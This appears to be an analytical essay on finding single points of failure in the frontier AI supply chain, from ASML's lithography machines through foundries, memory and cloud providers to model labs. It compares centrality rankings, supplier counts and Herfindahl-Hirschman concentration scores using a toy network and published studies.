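# Finding Single Points of Failure in the Frontier AI Supply Chain

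## The AI supply chain and what a single point of failure is

The AI supply chain is the network that runs from the makers of chipmaking equipment, through chip factories and data centres, to the companies that train AI models and the people who use them. A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the system because nothing can replace it in time. The term comes from engineering, where the usual remedy is a spare, such as a second generator. Frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, depends on several steps with few substitutes, including one essential machine that only one company in the world makes.

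Nobody has a complete map of the AI supply chain, because many contracts are private and the same company is often a supplier, customer and investor. Analysts therefore have to infer which suppliers matter most. Some rank organisations by their connections, some count the suppliers at each step, and some estimate what the rest of the network would lose if one supplier stopped. Supply can stop by accident, as when a data centre fails, or because someone lawfully denies it, as when a government refuses an export licence or a provider ends a contract.

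### From lithography machine to API

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, as training and running a large model requires. NVIDIA, the American company that sells most of them, designs its chips with specialised software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and relies on other companies to make them.

Chip manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on it, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Its rivals Nikon and Canon have not managed to bring one into use, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. ASML has its own specialist suppliers, including the German optics firm Carl Zeiss, and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

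The lithography machine goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry also uses equipment for depositing, etching, cleaning and inspecting from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Drawing on OECD work, Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that chipmaking can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. NVIDIA's annual report (2026) names two foundries, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. TSMC is the main one for advanced accelerators. The foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing.

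A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the die. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American firm, make nearly all of it. The amount per accelerator is growing. NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, up from 141 on the earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

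Packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a foundry makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships.

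Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final products. Cloud companies install them in data centres, supply power, cooling and networking, and rent out the computing capacity. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest; Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave also serve AI developers. Marciniak points out that a missing network switch or cooling unit can delay a whole installation even after the accelerators have arrived.

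A lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses this rented or owned computing to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it performs well. Most customers then use the model through an API, a connection to a model that stays on its provider's computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run their own copy. If a supplier withdraws, an API customer loses access to the model, while someone with a downloaded copy keeps it but needs accelerators for as long as they run it. NVIDIA says that running models has overtaken training as the main use of its chips.

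### Nodes, links and a small example

A map of the supply chain represents it as nodes and links. A node is an organisation, facility or service, and a link is a recorded relation between two nodes, usually one supplying the other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to draw such a map of organisations. Its supply links run from the upstream organisation that provides something to the downstream one that receives it. These terms are relative, so a cloud provider can be downstream of NVIDIA and upstream of a lab. A node's descendants are all the nodes reachable by following supply links downstream from it, and a stoppage at the node can in principle affect any of them.

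Links in the supply chain do not always run in one direction. NVIDIA has invested in CoreWeave, sells it chips and has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until 2032, and ASML, at the far upstream end, owns a stake in the French model developer Mistral, the OECD reports. Cen and colleagues observe that there is no clear upstream or downstream where links form a loop. The chip designer and the foundry also form a small loop, since the design goes to TSMC and the finished dies come back. Supply maps usually show only the movement of the dies, because the foundry is the supplier.

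A toy network is easier to reason about than thousands of real firms. The one below has eight nodes and nine links.

| Node | Receives from | Supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | – | Foundry |
| Foundry | Lithography | Designer 1, Designer 2 |
| Designer 1 | Foundry | Cloud 1, Cloud 2 |
| Designer 2 | Foundry | Cloud 2 |
| Cloud 1 | Designer 1 | Lab A |
| Cloud 2 | Designer 1, Designer 2 | Lab A, Lab B |
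| Lab A | Cloud 1, Cloud 2 | – |
| Lab B | Cloud 2 | – |

This simplified supply chain leaves out memory, packaging, electricity and the users of the models, but it has the features that cause trouble in practice: few suppliers at the top, two competitors that share a supplier, and one lab that can choose between clouds while another can't.

### Substitutes and complements

Two arrows into Lab A, one from each cloud, can mean that the clouds are substitutes or that they are complements. If Lab A can run any of its work on either cloud, they are substitutes, and losing Cloud 1 means losing some capacity at most. If the lab trains its models on Cloud 1, serves its customers from Cloud 2, and can move neither job, they are complements, and losing either one stops part of its business. A map that records only who supplies whom looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much damage losing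 a cloud would do.

The effect grows as it passes down the chain. If suppliers are substitutes at every stage, losing Designer 1 leaves Cloud 1 without chips, but Cloud 2 can buy from Designer 2 and both labs can still rent from Cloud 2. If they are complements at every stage, the same loss stops both clouds and then both labs.

Real accelerators mix the two. Logic dies, memory and packaging are complements, while the three memory makers are, roughly, substitutes for one another. The number of accelerators that can be finished is therefore

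accelerators = min(logic, memory, packaging), where memory = SK Hynix + Samsung + Micron,

with each quantity counted in accelerators' worth of parts. Take invented figures: dies and packaging for 100 accelerators, and memory for 30, 25 and 15 from the three makers. Output is 70. If the smallest memory maker stops, output falls to 55. If packaging stops, it falls to zero, however much memory is in the warehouse. Adding logic dies changes nothing in any of these cases.

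A second supplier is a substitute only if it has spare capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out, so although any of them could make the part, none could quickly make the missing quantity. Some suppliers also look like competitors on an industry list but are not. Marciniak describes the big equipment makers as "complementary rather than interchangeable", since a factory that lacks one class of essential machine cannot produce, even if it has all the others.

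Suppose two suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing, independently. A buyer who can use either loses both only 1% of the time, while a buyer who needs both is stopped 19% of the time. Firms therefore keep several suppliers for each essential input. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models this behaviour mathematically. Each firm in the model needs several inputs, can find more than one source for each, and pays to make its supply relationships more reliable. Overall production then withstands the failure of individual relationships, but under some conditions an arbitrarily small shock to the whole system produces an arbitrarily steep fall in output.

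That result is about networks in general, and the model contains no data on chips, but at least one of the conditions behind it is present in the AI chain, where spares are not independent. In the toy network, Cloud 2 buys from two designers, but both buy from the same foundry, so a stoppage there takes out both together. The 1% calculated above holds only if the causes of failure are separate. Marciniak concludes that diversification has to be checked stage by stage, because a second chip designer adds little protection if it shares a foundry, a packaging line or a memory supplier with the first.

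### How long is too long

Whether a supplier counts as a single point of failure depends on how its time to recover compares with its customers' time to survive. Time to recover is how long a failed supplier takes to return to full function. Time to survive is how long its customers can carry on without it, using stocks and alternatives. If a repair takes ten weeks, customers with twelve weeks of stock are unharmed, while those with only six weeks of stock face a four-week shortage.

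The relevant times differ enormously along the chain. If Cloud 2 goes down, Lab B stops within minutes, but given some months it might rent computing elsewhere. Cloud 2 is a single point of failure for Lab B over a day and perhaps not over a year. (For Lab A, if its clouds are substitutes, it is not one at all, so the term also needs an answer to "for whom?")

Losing a foundry, by contrast, would be felt slowly but would be hard to repair. If dies stopped coming today, those already made would keep finished accelerators arriving for about 16 weeks, provided that memory and packaging held out. Even after that, the accelerators already in data centres would keep running, so the industry would lose the ability to add or replace accelerators long before it lost its existing models. But the most advanced foundries take years to build, as the OECD notes, so the lost supply would be very hard to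 replace. A halt in deliveries of lithography machines would take even longer to be felt, because installed machines keep printing as long as spare parts and service continue. Buyers who want new machines have no other supplier, and *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes customers trying to secure orders for 2030.

Switching to a nominal substitute also takes time. If a cloud provider replaces Designer 1's accelerators with Designer 2's, its customers may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, so Designer 2 may be a poor substitute this month but an adequate one next year.

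### Three reasons for looking

Which suppliers count as critical depends on why someone is looking for them. Someone who wants to keep supply going, such as a cloud provider's purchasing manager or a ministry worried about shortages, looks for nodes whose failure would last longer than the stocks. The remedy is usually more suppliers, more stock or quicker repair. In the toy network, this person would worry about Lithography and Foundry, and also about Cloud 2 if the concern is Lab B's supply.

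Denying supply requires a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few firms or countries that they can withhold it from others. A chokepoint need not be a single point of failure. None of the three memory makers is the only source, but the South Korean and US governments have authority over the companies that make nearly all the memory. Denial is also of little use unless it is selective. Foundry can cut off Lab B only by refusing to supply both designers, which also harms Lab A, whereas Cloud 2 can refuse Lab B alone. The refusal also has to last, which is doubtful if the target has stocks or can find another source.

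Oversight means learning what developers build and being able to set conditions on it. It generally depends on the supplier continuing to supply the customer, because a cloud provider that has cut off a lab can no longer see its work. An overseer also cares about information more than the other two do. The maker of a lithography machine indirectly supplies every lab in the toy network, but it has no obvious way of knowing which model someone will train years later on chips made with that machine.

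These purposes can conflict. A third cloud would make Lab B less vulnerable to outages, but it would also weaken Cloud 2's power to refuse Lab B and give the overseer another company to watch.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether centrality, any score of importance computed from the pattern of links, predicts harm. Cen and colleagues find Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of their main rankings, though the order varies with the score used. Counting suppliers gives a different picture. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds the cloud market far less concentrated than EUV lithography, where ASML has the whole market. Marciniak doubts that firms at different stages can be ranked on one scale, since revenue, factory capacity and control of an irreplaceable input are different kinds of importance. The substitutes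 problem gives some reason to doubt that centrality predicts harm, though a well-connected firm may still be the one whose failure the most customers notice.

Another question is where to intervene. If upstream control gives influence over everything downstream, the best node for denying access might also be the best for oversight, and governments could concentrate on chips and the machines that make them. If oversight depends on knowing who is doing what, cloud providers and labs look more promising, even where customers can switch between them.

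The last question is whether control of a supply step lasts once it is used to restrict supply. In the short run, a buyer cut off from an irreplaceable input has few options, and no competitor has yet matched ASML's EUV machines. Marciniak argues that, over a longer period, restrictions encourage stockpiling, domestic research and parallel industries. NVIDIA similarly states in its February 2026 filing that its exclusion from China's data-centre market helped its competitors build larger ecosystems of developers and customers. NVIDIA has an interest in making this claim because it wants to sell in China, but the claim can be checked against what Chinese chipmakers and their customers have done since.

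## Ranking organisations by their connections

Ranking organisations by their connections takes far less information than estimating the harm from losing one. To estimate the harm, an analyst needs to know each factory's spare capacity, each buyer's stocks and how long it takes to approve a new supplier, and firms seldom publish any of these. They do announce their customers, investors and partners, to attract more. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on an early version of Cen and colleagues' map, Cen (2025) explained that the project deliberately uses only public sources so that its gaps show how much companies keep behind confidentiality clauses.

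A map can also expose dependencies that no single firm knows about. In the toy network, every chip comes from one foundry, but Lab A might reasonably think it has a backup because it rents from two clouds. Its contracts name the clouds, and the clouds' contracts name the designers, so only someone who puts the contracts together would notice the shared foundry. Cen and colleagues record a real chain in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft Azure. OpenAI could therefore affect ByteDance through a contract that ByteDance is not party to.

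If the map is complete, a stoppage can interrupt supplies only to the stopped node's descendants. The list of descendants therefore includes every firm that will run short, though some firms on it may not. A ministry that hears of a factory fire can use this list to decide which firms to call first. A computer can produce the list in seconds, even for thousands of firms, and analysts can update it every month as new contracts appear.

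### Five scores

Cen and colleagues use five centrality scores that matter here. Each is based on a different assumption about what moves along the links. They describe the scores in words, so the formulas below are the standard ones.

Degree is the simplest:

degree(v) = number of v's suppliers + number of v's customers

Degree counts every link equally and ignores everything beyond a node's immediate neighbours. Cloud 2 has the highest degree in the toy network, with two suppliers and two customers. Lithography has one customer and no suppliers, so its degree is 1, the same as Lab B's.

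Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes that a path connects. Every path to Lab B from Lithography, Foundry or either designer passes through Cloud 2, which gives Cloud 2 4 points. It also lies on two of the three shortest paths to Lab A from Lithography, two of the three from Foundry, one of the two from Designer 1, and the only one from Designer 2. These add 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 1, for a total of 6.83. Foundry lies on every path from Lithography to the six nodes below it and scores 6.

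Betweenness is calculated as if goods take the route with the fewest intermediaries and split equally between tied routes, but real supplies may not move this way. Suppose Cloud 2 starts designing its own chip and orders it directly from Foundry. This link creates a shorter route, so Designer 1's betweenness drops from 5.33 to 2, even if Cloud 2 still buys nearly all its chips from the two designers.

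PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, gives a node credit for its links from nodes that themselves have a lot of credit:

PageRank(v) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ PageRank(u) / (number of u's customers)

The sum covers v's suppliers, n is the number of nodes, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each supplier divides its credit equally among its customers, whatever the size of their orders. A node without customers divides its credit equally among all nodes. Credit follows the arrows and collects at the bottom of the chain, so Lab A ranks first with 0.22 and Lithography last with 0.06. If the analyst reverses the arrows, so that customers pass credit to their suppliers, Lithography ranks first with 0.26. Someone looking for critical suppliers therefore has to check the direction of the arrows before reading a PageRank table.

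A node's descendant count is the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Ranking by this count assumes that a stoppage passes in full through every link, as if nobody had stocks or a second supplier. Lithography ranks first because all seven other nodes depend on it.

SpringRank places nodes on a vertical scale. It treats each link as a spring that is relaxed when the supplier sits exactly one step above its customer, and finds the positions s that put the least total strain on the springs:

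strain = ½ Σ (s(supplier) − s(customer) − 1)²

In the toy network every spring can relax completely, because every link leads exactly one stage down. If the labs are at height 0, the clouds are at 1, the designers at 2, Foundry at 3 and Lithography at 4. The method is most useful when the network has loops. If three firms supply one another in a circle, no arrangement lets every spring relax completely, and the one with the least strain has all three firms at the same height. If firm X supplies firm Y in three recorded deals and Y supplies X in one, X ends up half a step above Y.

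| Node | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Descendants | Descendants within two steps | SpringRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Foundry | 3 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Designer 1 | 3 | 5.33 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Designer 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cloud 1 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud 2 | 4 | 6.83 | 0.18 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lab A | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
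| Lab B | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lithography ranks first or last depending on the score. Its betweenness is zero because the map stops there, with nothing upstream, so Lithography is always at the end of a path and never between two other nodes. Adding one firm, an optics maker that supplies Lithography, raises Lithography's betweenness from 0 to 7. Foundry's doubles to 12, overtaking Cloud 2, which reaches only 8.5, although nothing about the foundry or the cloud has changed.

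Cloud 2 has the highest betweenness here, but its loss is not the most damaging. If Lab A can substitute one cloud for the other, losing Cloud 2 stops only Lab B, whereas losing Foundry eventually cuts off both labs' supply of new chips. SpringRank gives the two clouds the same score, although Lab B depends entirely on Cloud 2 and not at all on the other. The score reflects a node's position in the chain, and a node high in the chain can still be easy to replace.

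### A map of 4,520 organisations

Cen and colleagues built the largest public map of the AI supply chain that anyone has analysed with these scores. They started with 36 "seed" organisations, mostly model developers but also NVIDIA, Huawei and data companies such as Snowflake. For each seed and each month from November 2022, their software searched Google for terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", with extra searches of TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. This produced more than 13,000 documents. They then ran each document twice through an OpenAI language model, gpt-5.6-luna, to list every relationship described in it, including the two organisations, the type of relationship, its direction and whether it was established, proposed or over.

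The researchers started with just over 100,000 extracted relationships. They removed individual people, competition, public comments and relationships that had ended. They merged names, so that DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all became Google, and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. They counted a relationship once if several documents reported it in the same month. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

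*Finding Single Points of Failure in the Frontier AI Supply Chain* checked the language model's work by comparing 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. Forty-five were right in every field examined. Four could not be checked, two of them because the page had gone, and one listed a completed investment as proposed. One error in 46 is a good result, but with a sample this small the true error rate could be as high as about one in nine. The check covered the names, type and status of each relationship but not its direction, on which SpringRank and the descendant count depend entirely. It also did not measure how many real links are missing, which matters for centrality too.

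The table below shows the leaders on each score. The top four rows cover most kinds of established relationship, including investment and partnership, while the SpringRank row covers only supply relationships.

| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Google (1,345) | NVIDIA (1,163) | Microsoft (1,031) |
| Betweenness | Google (0.163) | NVIDIA (0.120) | Microsoft (0.115) |
| PageRank | OpenAI (0.051) | NVIDIA (0.0437) | Google (0.0436) |
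| Descendants within two steps | NVIDIA (1,817) | Google (1,773) | Microsoft (1,737) |
| SpringRank | TSMC (1.60) | Groq (1.41) | Crusoe (1.25) |

OpenAI's lead on PageRank makes sense if scores pass from suppliers and investors to the organisations they supply and fund, as they do in the toy network. Among supply links alone, NVIDIA's PageRank is only a third of OpenAI's, which would be odd if PageRank measured power over supply.

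The descendant counts do little to separate the big firms, because any firm that supplies a hub also counts that hub's customers as descendants. NVIDIA has about four times the degree of the data company Databricks but only 1.3 times as many descendants within two steps. Through supply links alone, Google has 1,019 descendants within two steps, Amazon 1,018 and NVIDIA 1,017, so one missing press release could reverse their order.

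Many links do not represent dependence. A sample that Cen and colleagues publish from their data relationships includes a link from Google to the developer Inflection AI, because users can log in to Inflection with a Google account. Another runs from Meta to TechCrunch, because Meta answered a journalist's questions about its training data. An unweighted score counts each of these links as much as TSMC's production of NVIDIA's chips. The links also differ in direction. A supply link runs from supplier to customer, but under the labelling rules a "one-sided dependency", in which one firm builds on another's product without a supply deal, runs from the dependent firm to the one it relies on. The rankings for most kinds of relationship mix the two, so some of the firms they count as "descendants" are upstream. The supply-only rankings avoid this problem.

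### Who gets searched for

All fifteen organisations in the main ranking are seeds, as are all fifteen in the version restricted to supply. This does not make the ranking wrong, since the researchers chose the seeds for their prominence and prominent firms do have many partners. But the researchers searched for each seed every month for four years, so seeds will accumulate more recorded links than firms that appear only in news stories about others. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of seeds skews their rankings, and it is likely the main reason Snowflake appears in the top ten while TSMC is not in the top fifteen.

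SpringRank reverses the pattern, with no seeds among its six most upstream suppliers (TSMC, Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom) or its six most downstream customers (the United States, India, US federal agencies, the US military, Uber and Salesforce). One likely reason is that the searches find both a seed's suppliers and its customers, which pulls the seed towards the middle of the scale. For other organisations, the searches mainly find dealings with seeds, so those that sell to seeds rank near the upstream end and those that buy from them rank near the downstream end.

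Ranking TSMC furthest upstream is a success for the method, because the software used only the direction of the links and had no information about how chips are made. The rankings just below TSMC are less convincing. Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN run data centres filled with other companies' chips, yet all three rank further upstream than NVIDIA, which designs such chips and is not in the top six.

Cen and colleagues also looked for organisations that connect different parts of the network. They used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into communities, with many links inside each and fewer between them, and then counted each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459, NVIDIA 443 and Anthropic 350. In the part of the network concerned with chips and computing, NVIDIA has the most with 165, compared with 48 for AMD, and TSMC is eighth with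 27.

Cen and colleagues conclude from this that the network is sensitive to the failure of the bridging firms. The figures only weakly support this, because a bridge is critical when there are few other routes across, and about 55% of all links cross between communities. Cen and colleagues did not remove Google from the network to see which parts would become disconnected. The communities are also mixed. One groups DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei with the United States, whose most persistent recorded tie to China is regulation.

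### The missing lithography maker

ASML, on which every advanced chip depends, appears in none of these rankings, nor in any of the ranking tables in the appendix. The data does include it as a shareholder in Mistral, one of its distant customers. Cen and colleagues list its €1.3 billion investment, which gave it a stake of about 11% and an advisory seat.

Much of this is due to the search. ASML's main customers are chipmakers such as TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, none of which is a seed. TSMC sells directly to NVIDIA, which is a seed, so articles about NVIDIA often mention TSMC. ASML is one step further from NVIDIA. A report that TSMC had bought twenty lithography machines would enter the data only if it turned up in a search for one of the 36 seeds.

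The tables' selection rules make this worse. The main ranking lists the organisations with the highest degree and then reports their other scores, so a supplier with few links cannot appear there, however many descendants it has. The SpringRank table includes only organisations with at least 50 recorded links, counting repeats in different months. Counting repeats favours famous organisations such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which appear together in all 48 months covered.

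Even with a complete map, most of the scores would understate the importance of a firm in ASML's position. ASML's degree is low because few companies can afford its most advanced machines, and its betweenness is low because it stands near the start of the chain. Cen and colleagues count descendants only two steps down, which leaves out most of the firms that depend on ASML. In the toy network, this limit cuts Lithography's descendants from 7 to 3 and moves it from first place to joint third. Of the five scores, only SpringRank should favour ASML, though an unrestricted count of descendants would too.

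### Starting from the chip industry

A study from Liverpool John Moores University offers a rough check on how much the scores depend on where the search starts, because it starts with chip companies instead of model developers. In *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain*, Graham, Dani and Gregoriou (2026) took the companies in two Bloomberg stock indices of leading semiconductor firms and looked up their suppliers and customers in a commercial Bloomberg database. The resulting network had 122 firms and 140 links. They ranked the firms by betweenness and called the top eight the industry's bottlenecks.

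They then studied each of the eight separately, using a matrix that purchasing managers have used since the 1980s but reversing it to show the supplier's point of view. The matrix sorts business relationships by how much one side depends on the other and how much money is involved. "Strategic" relationships are high on both measures, and "non-critical" ones are low on both. "Bottleneck" relationships combine strong dependence with little money, and "leverage" relationships combine weak dependence with a lot of money.

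| Firm | Betweenness | Direct partners | Place in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 4,850 | 39 | Strategic |
| Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA) | 2,848 | 24 | Bottleneck |
| Cadence | 2,441 | 25 | Non-critical |
| Synopsys | 2,378 | 24 | Non-critical |
| Tokyo Electron | 2,239 | 26 | Leverage |
| Lam Research | 1,913 | 22 | Bottleneck |
| NVIDIA | 1,756 | 4 | Leverage |
| ASML | 1,201 | 15 | Strategic |

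Here ASML does appear, so where the search starts matters a great deal. But it comes eighth, with a quarter of TSMC's score and half that of Cadence or Synopsys. Those two sell chip-design software and compete with each other, while ASML has no competitor in EUV. The search can explain why ASML vanished from one map; its low place on a map of its own industry has more to do with betweenness. (The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the two studies also define links differently.)

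In the matrix, TSMC stays in the top class and ASML rises from eighth place to join it. Graham and colleagues classify Cadence and Synopsys, third and fourth by betweenness, as non-critical because customers have alternatives. They conclude that TSMC and ASML are the most critical firms. That conclusion is persuasive, but it depends on who could replace each firm, and the network doesn't contain that information.

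Their network also has only 140 links between 122 firms, when connecting them all takes at least 121. Most pairs of firms therefore have just one route between them, and any firm with two dozen partners is bound to score highly. NVIDIA has four partners in the network, but it names more suppliers than that in its own annual report. Applied Materials, Samsung and Micron are not among the fifteen highest scores, while Chips&Media, a small Korean designer of video circuits, comes twelfth, ahead of Infineon, one of Europe's largest chipmakers. Graham and colleagues caution that the database covers mainly large listed companies and leaves out suppliers further up the chain.

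TSMC's score of 4,850 also raises doubt about whether the calculation took account of the direction of the links. In a directed network of 122 firms without loops, the highest possible score is 3,660, for a firm with 60 others upstream and 61 downstream. Either the network contains large loops or the calculation ignored direction, in which case two firms count as connected through TSMC merely because both sell to it.

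The count of eight firms also depends on the statistical rule used to find where the scores level off. One rule gave eight and another gave fifteen. Graham and colleagues found that betweenness agreed closely with other ways of counting connections but only weakly with a measure based on their value. On a scale where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation, betweenness had a correlation of 0.86 with a firm's number of customers and 0.84 with PageRank, but only 0.29 with the score that weights a firm's outgoing links by their value.

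### Taking countries out of the network

An analyst can also delete nodes, instead of scoring them, and see what remains connected. *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), from the National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia, does this for trade in the materials and components that go into microelectronics, with countries as nodes and exports as links. It finds that for many key materials, removing the best-connected 10% of trading countries is enough to break up the entire network. The networks are strongly centralised, and a material often flows through a single place, as rare earths do through China.

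This is a severe test. If 150 countries trade in a material, the top 10% are fifteen countries, and few events short of a world war would remove them all at once. Fragmentation also differs from shortage. A fragment with both a mine and a refinery can keep operating, and a country that stays connected to the rest may still receive only half of what it needs.

NSDPI's next paper, *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis: Vulnerability* (2025), comes closer to the question of single points of failure. It uses United Nations trade data for 2017 to 2024 to rank individual countries by the shock that their removal would cause. The rankings differ for the United States and China, which a single list of the world's most central countries would hide. The United States is most exposed to exporters of processed inputs, especially China, the United Kingdom, Germany and the rest of the European Union.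 China depends less on its suppliers overall but relies heavily on Myanmar, Thailand and Brazil, which also matters to the United States.

National totals don't show whether a country has one irreplaceable exporter or twenty interchangeable ones.

### The objection from power grids

None of these studies compares its rankings with what happened in real disruptions. Engineers who study electricity grids have come closer, because they have detailed models of how failures spread. Network scientists had judged the vulnerability of power grids from their wiring diagrams alone in several papers, some of which contradicted one another. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested this approach in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*

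They took 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, with 29,261 nodes between them, and a standard test network. In each they simulated the loss of up to ten nodes, one after another, in five different orders: at random, by degree, by betweenness, and by the amount of power the nodes carried, either from the most down or from the least up. They then measured the damage in three ways. Two used only the pattern of links. The average path length shows how far apart the surviving nodes are, and connectivity loss shows how many generators the average node can no longer reach:

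connectivity loss = 1 − average of (generators a node can still reach / all generators)

The third measure was the size of the blackout, calculated with a model that approximates the physics of electric current. When a component fails in this model, the current redistributes and overloaded lines switch off, and this repeats until nothing is overloaded. The size of the blackout is the amount of demand that the grid can no longer meet.

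Across all the simulations, connectivity loss and blackout size had a correlation of 0.48, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. When the simulation removed nodes in order of betweenness, the correlation fell to 0.14. Many failures that left over 90% of the connections to generators intact still caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues conclude that measures based on wiring alone can mislead and could lead grid operators to protect the wrong places.

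Although the low correlations mean that connectivity loss is a poor guide to the size of a particular blackout, they do not mean that central nodes are unimportant. Hines and colleagues found that removing nodes by degree or betweenness caused notably larger blackouts than removing them at random, and they recommend protecting well-connected nodes. A centrality ranking can therefore be a sensible first list of places to inspect, even if it cannot be used to predict how bad any one failure would be.

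Sudden cascades should be rarer in supply chains than in power grids. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines within moments and can make them fail too, whereas a foundry's customers have weeks to react and people decide where the orders go. However, a map of connections leaves out more about a supply chain than about a grid, because one unit of electricity can replace any other, while a firm that runs out of memory chips cannot use logic dies instead.

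### Better maps

Defenders of centrality can reply that these failures come from crude maps, and that a map with directions and weights, drawn separately for each layer of the industry, would do better. The grid study directly supports adding weights. Targeting nodes by betweenness did the most harm to path length, and targeting them by degree caused the most connectivity loss, but targeting them by the power they carried caused the largest blackouts. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least.

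TSMC is the best evidence for taking the direction of connections into account. On the maps by Cen and colleagues, it is outside the top fifteen by degree and eighth among the bridges in the chips and computing layer, a ranking that ignores direction. It ranks first under SpringRank, which uses direction. Restricting the map to one layer clearly helps too, but less. It brings TSMC onto the list of bridges but leaves it below Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which buy the chips it makes.

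Links are harder to weight in a supply chain than in a power grid, where power is the obvious measure. The usual choice is money, which understates the importance of cheap inputs that nobody can do without. Graham and colleagues questioned a panel from the British chip industry and government, and one participant named the makers of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose, as a bottleneck. No photoresist maker is among their fifteen highest-scoring firms. Weighting the links by value would probably not add one, since a chipmaker spends far more on machines than on the coating.

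A more useful weight would reflect how hard it is to replace the supplier. Analysts can approximate this with market shares, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index uses to measure how concentrated a market is. They can also use simulations, as the Economic Systemic Risk Index does, to estimate how much of a network's output would be lost if one firm stopped producing. Both methods require data that a list of who deals with whom doesn't contain.

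## Counting the suppliers at each step

A list of the suppliers at each production step shows that ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, which is easy to miss on a map of connections. If every advanced accelerator has to go through a step that only one firm performs, production depends on that firm no matter how many customers it has.

Dividing production into steps also partly solves the substitutes problem. Suppliers of the same step are roughly substitutes, while the steps are complements, so an analyst can count the firms that could do the work at each step. Published market shares are often enough for this, even when the contracts are secret.

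### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Simply counting firms would treat three equal suppliers the same as one giant with two tiny rivals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes size into account by squaring each supplier's market share s, written as a fraction, and adding up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ s²

A step with a single supplier scores 10,000. For high-bandwidth memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share of the market at 57% in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's at 22% and Micron's at 21%. The score is 10,000 × (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²) = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

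Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For memory the result is 2.4, so SK Hynix's lead makes the market a little more concentrated than three equal firms would.

The HHI also has a direct meaning for someone worried about stoppages. Pick one unit of memory at random and suppose that its maker stops. There is a 57% chance that the maker is SK Hynix, in which case 57% of supply disappears, and so on for the other two. The average loss is 42% of supply, which is the HHI divided by 10,000. (This assumes that the surviving makers have no spare capacity and that a maker's chance of stopping is proportional to its size.)

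### From models to gallium

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu calculated the HHI for steps along the whole chain. The table shows the main results as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one firm) | 1,150 | 8.7 | Usage of one platform |
| Cloud | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue |
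| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Analysts' estimate |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Analysts' estimate |
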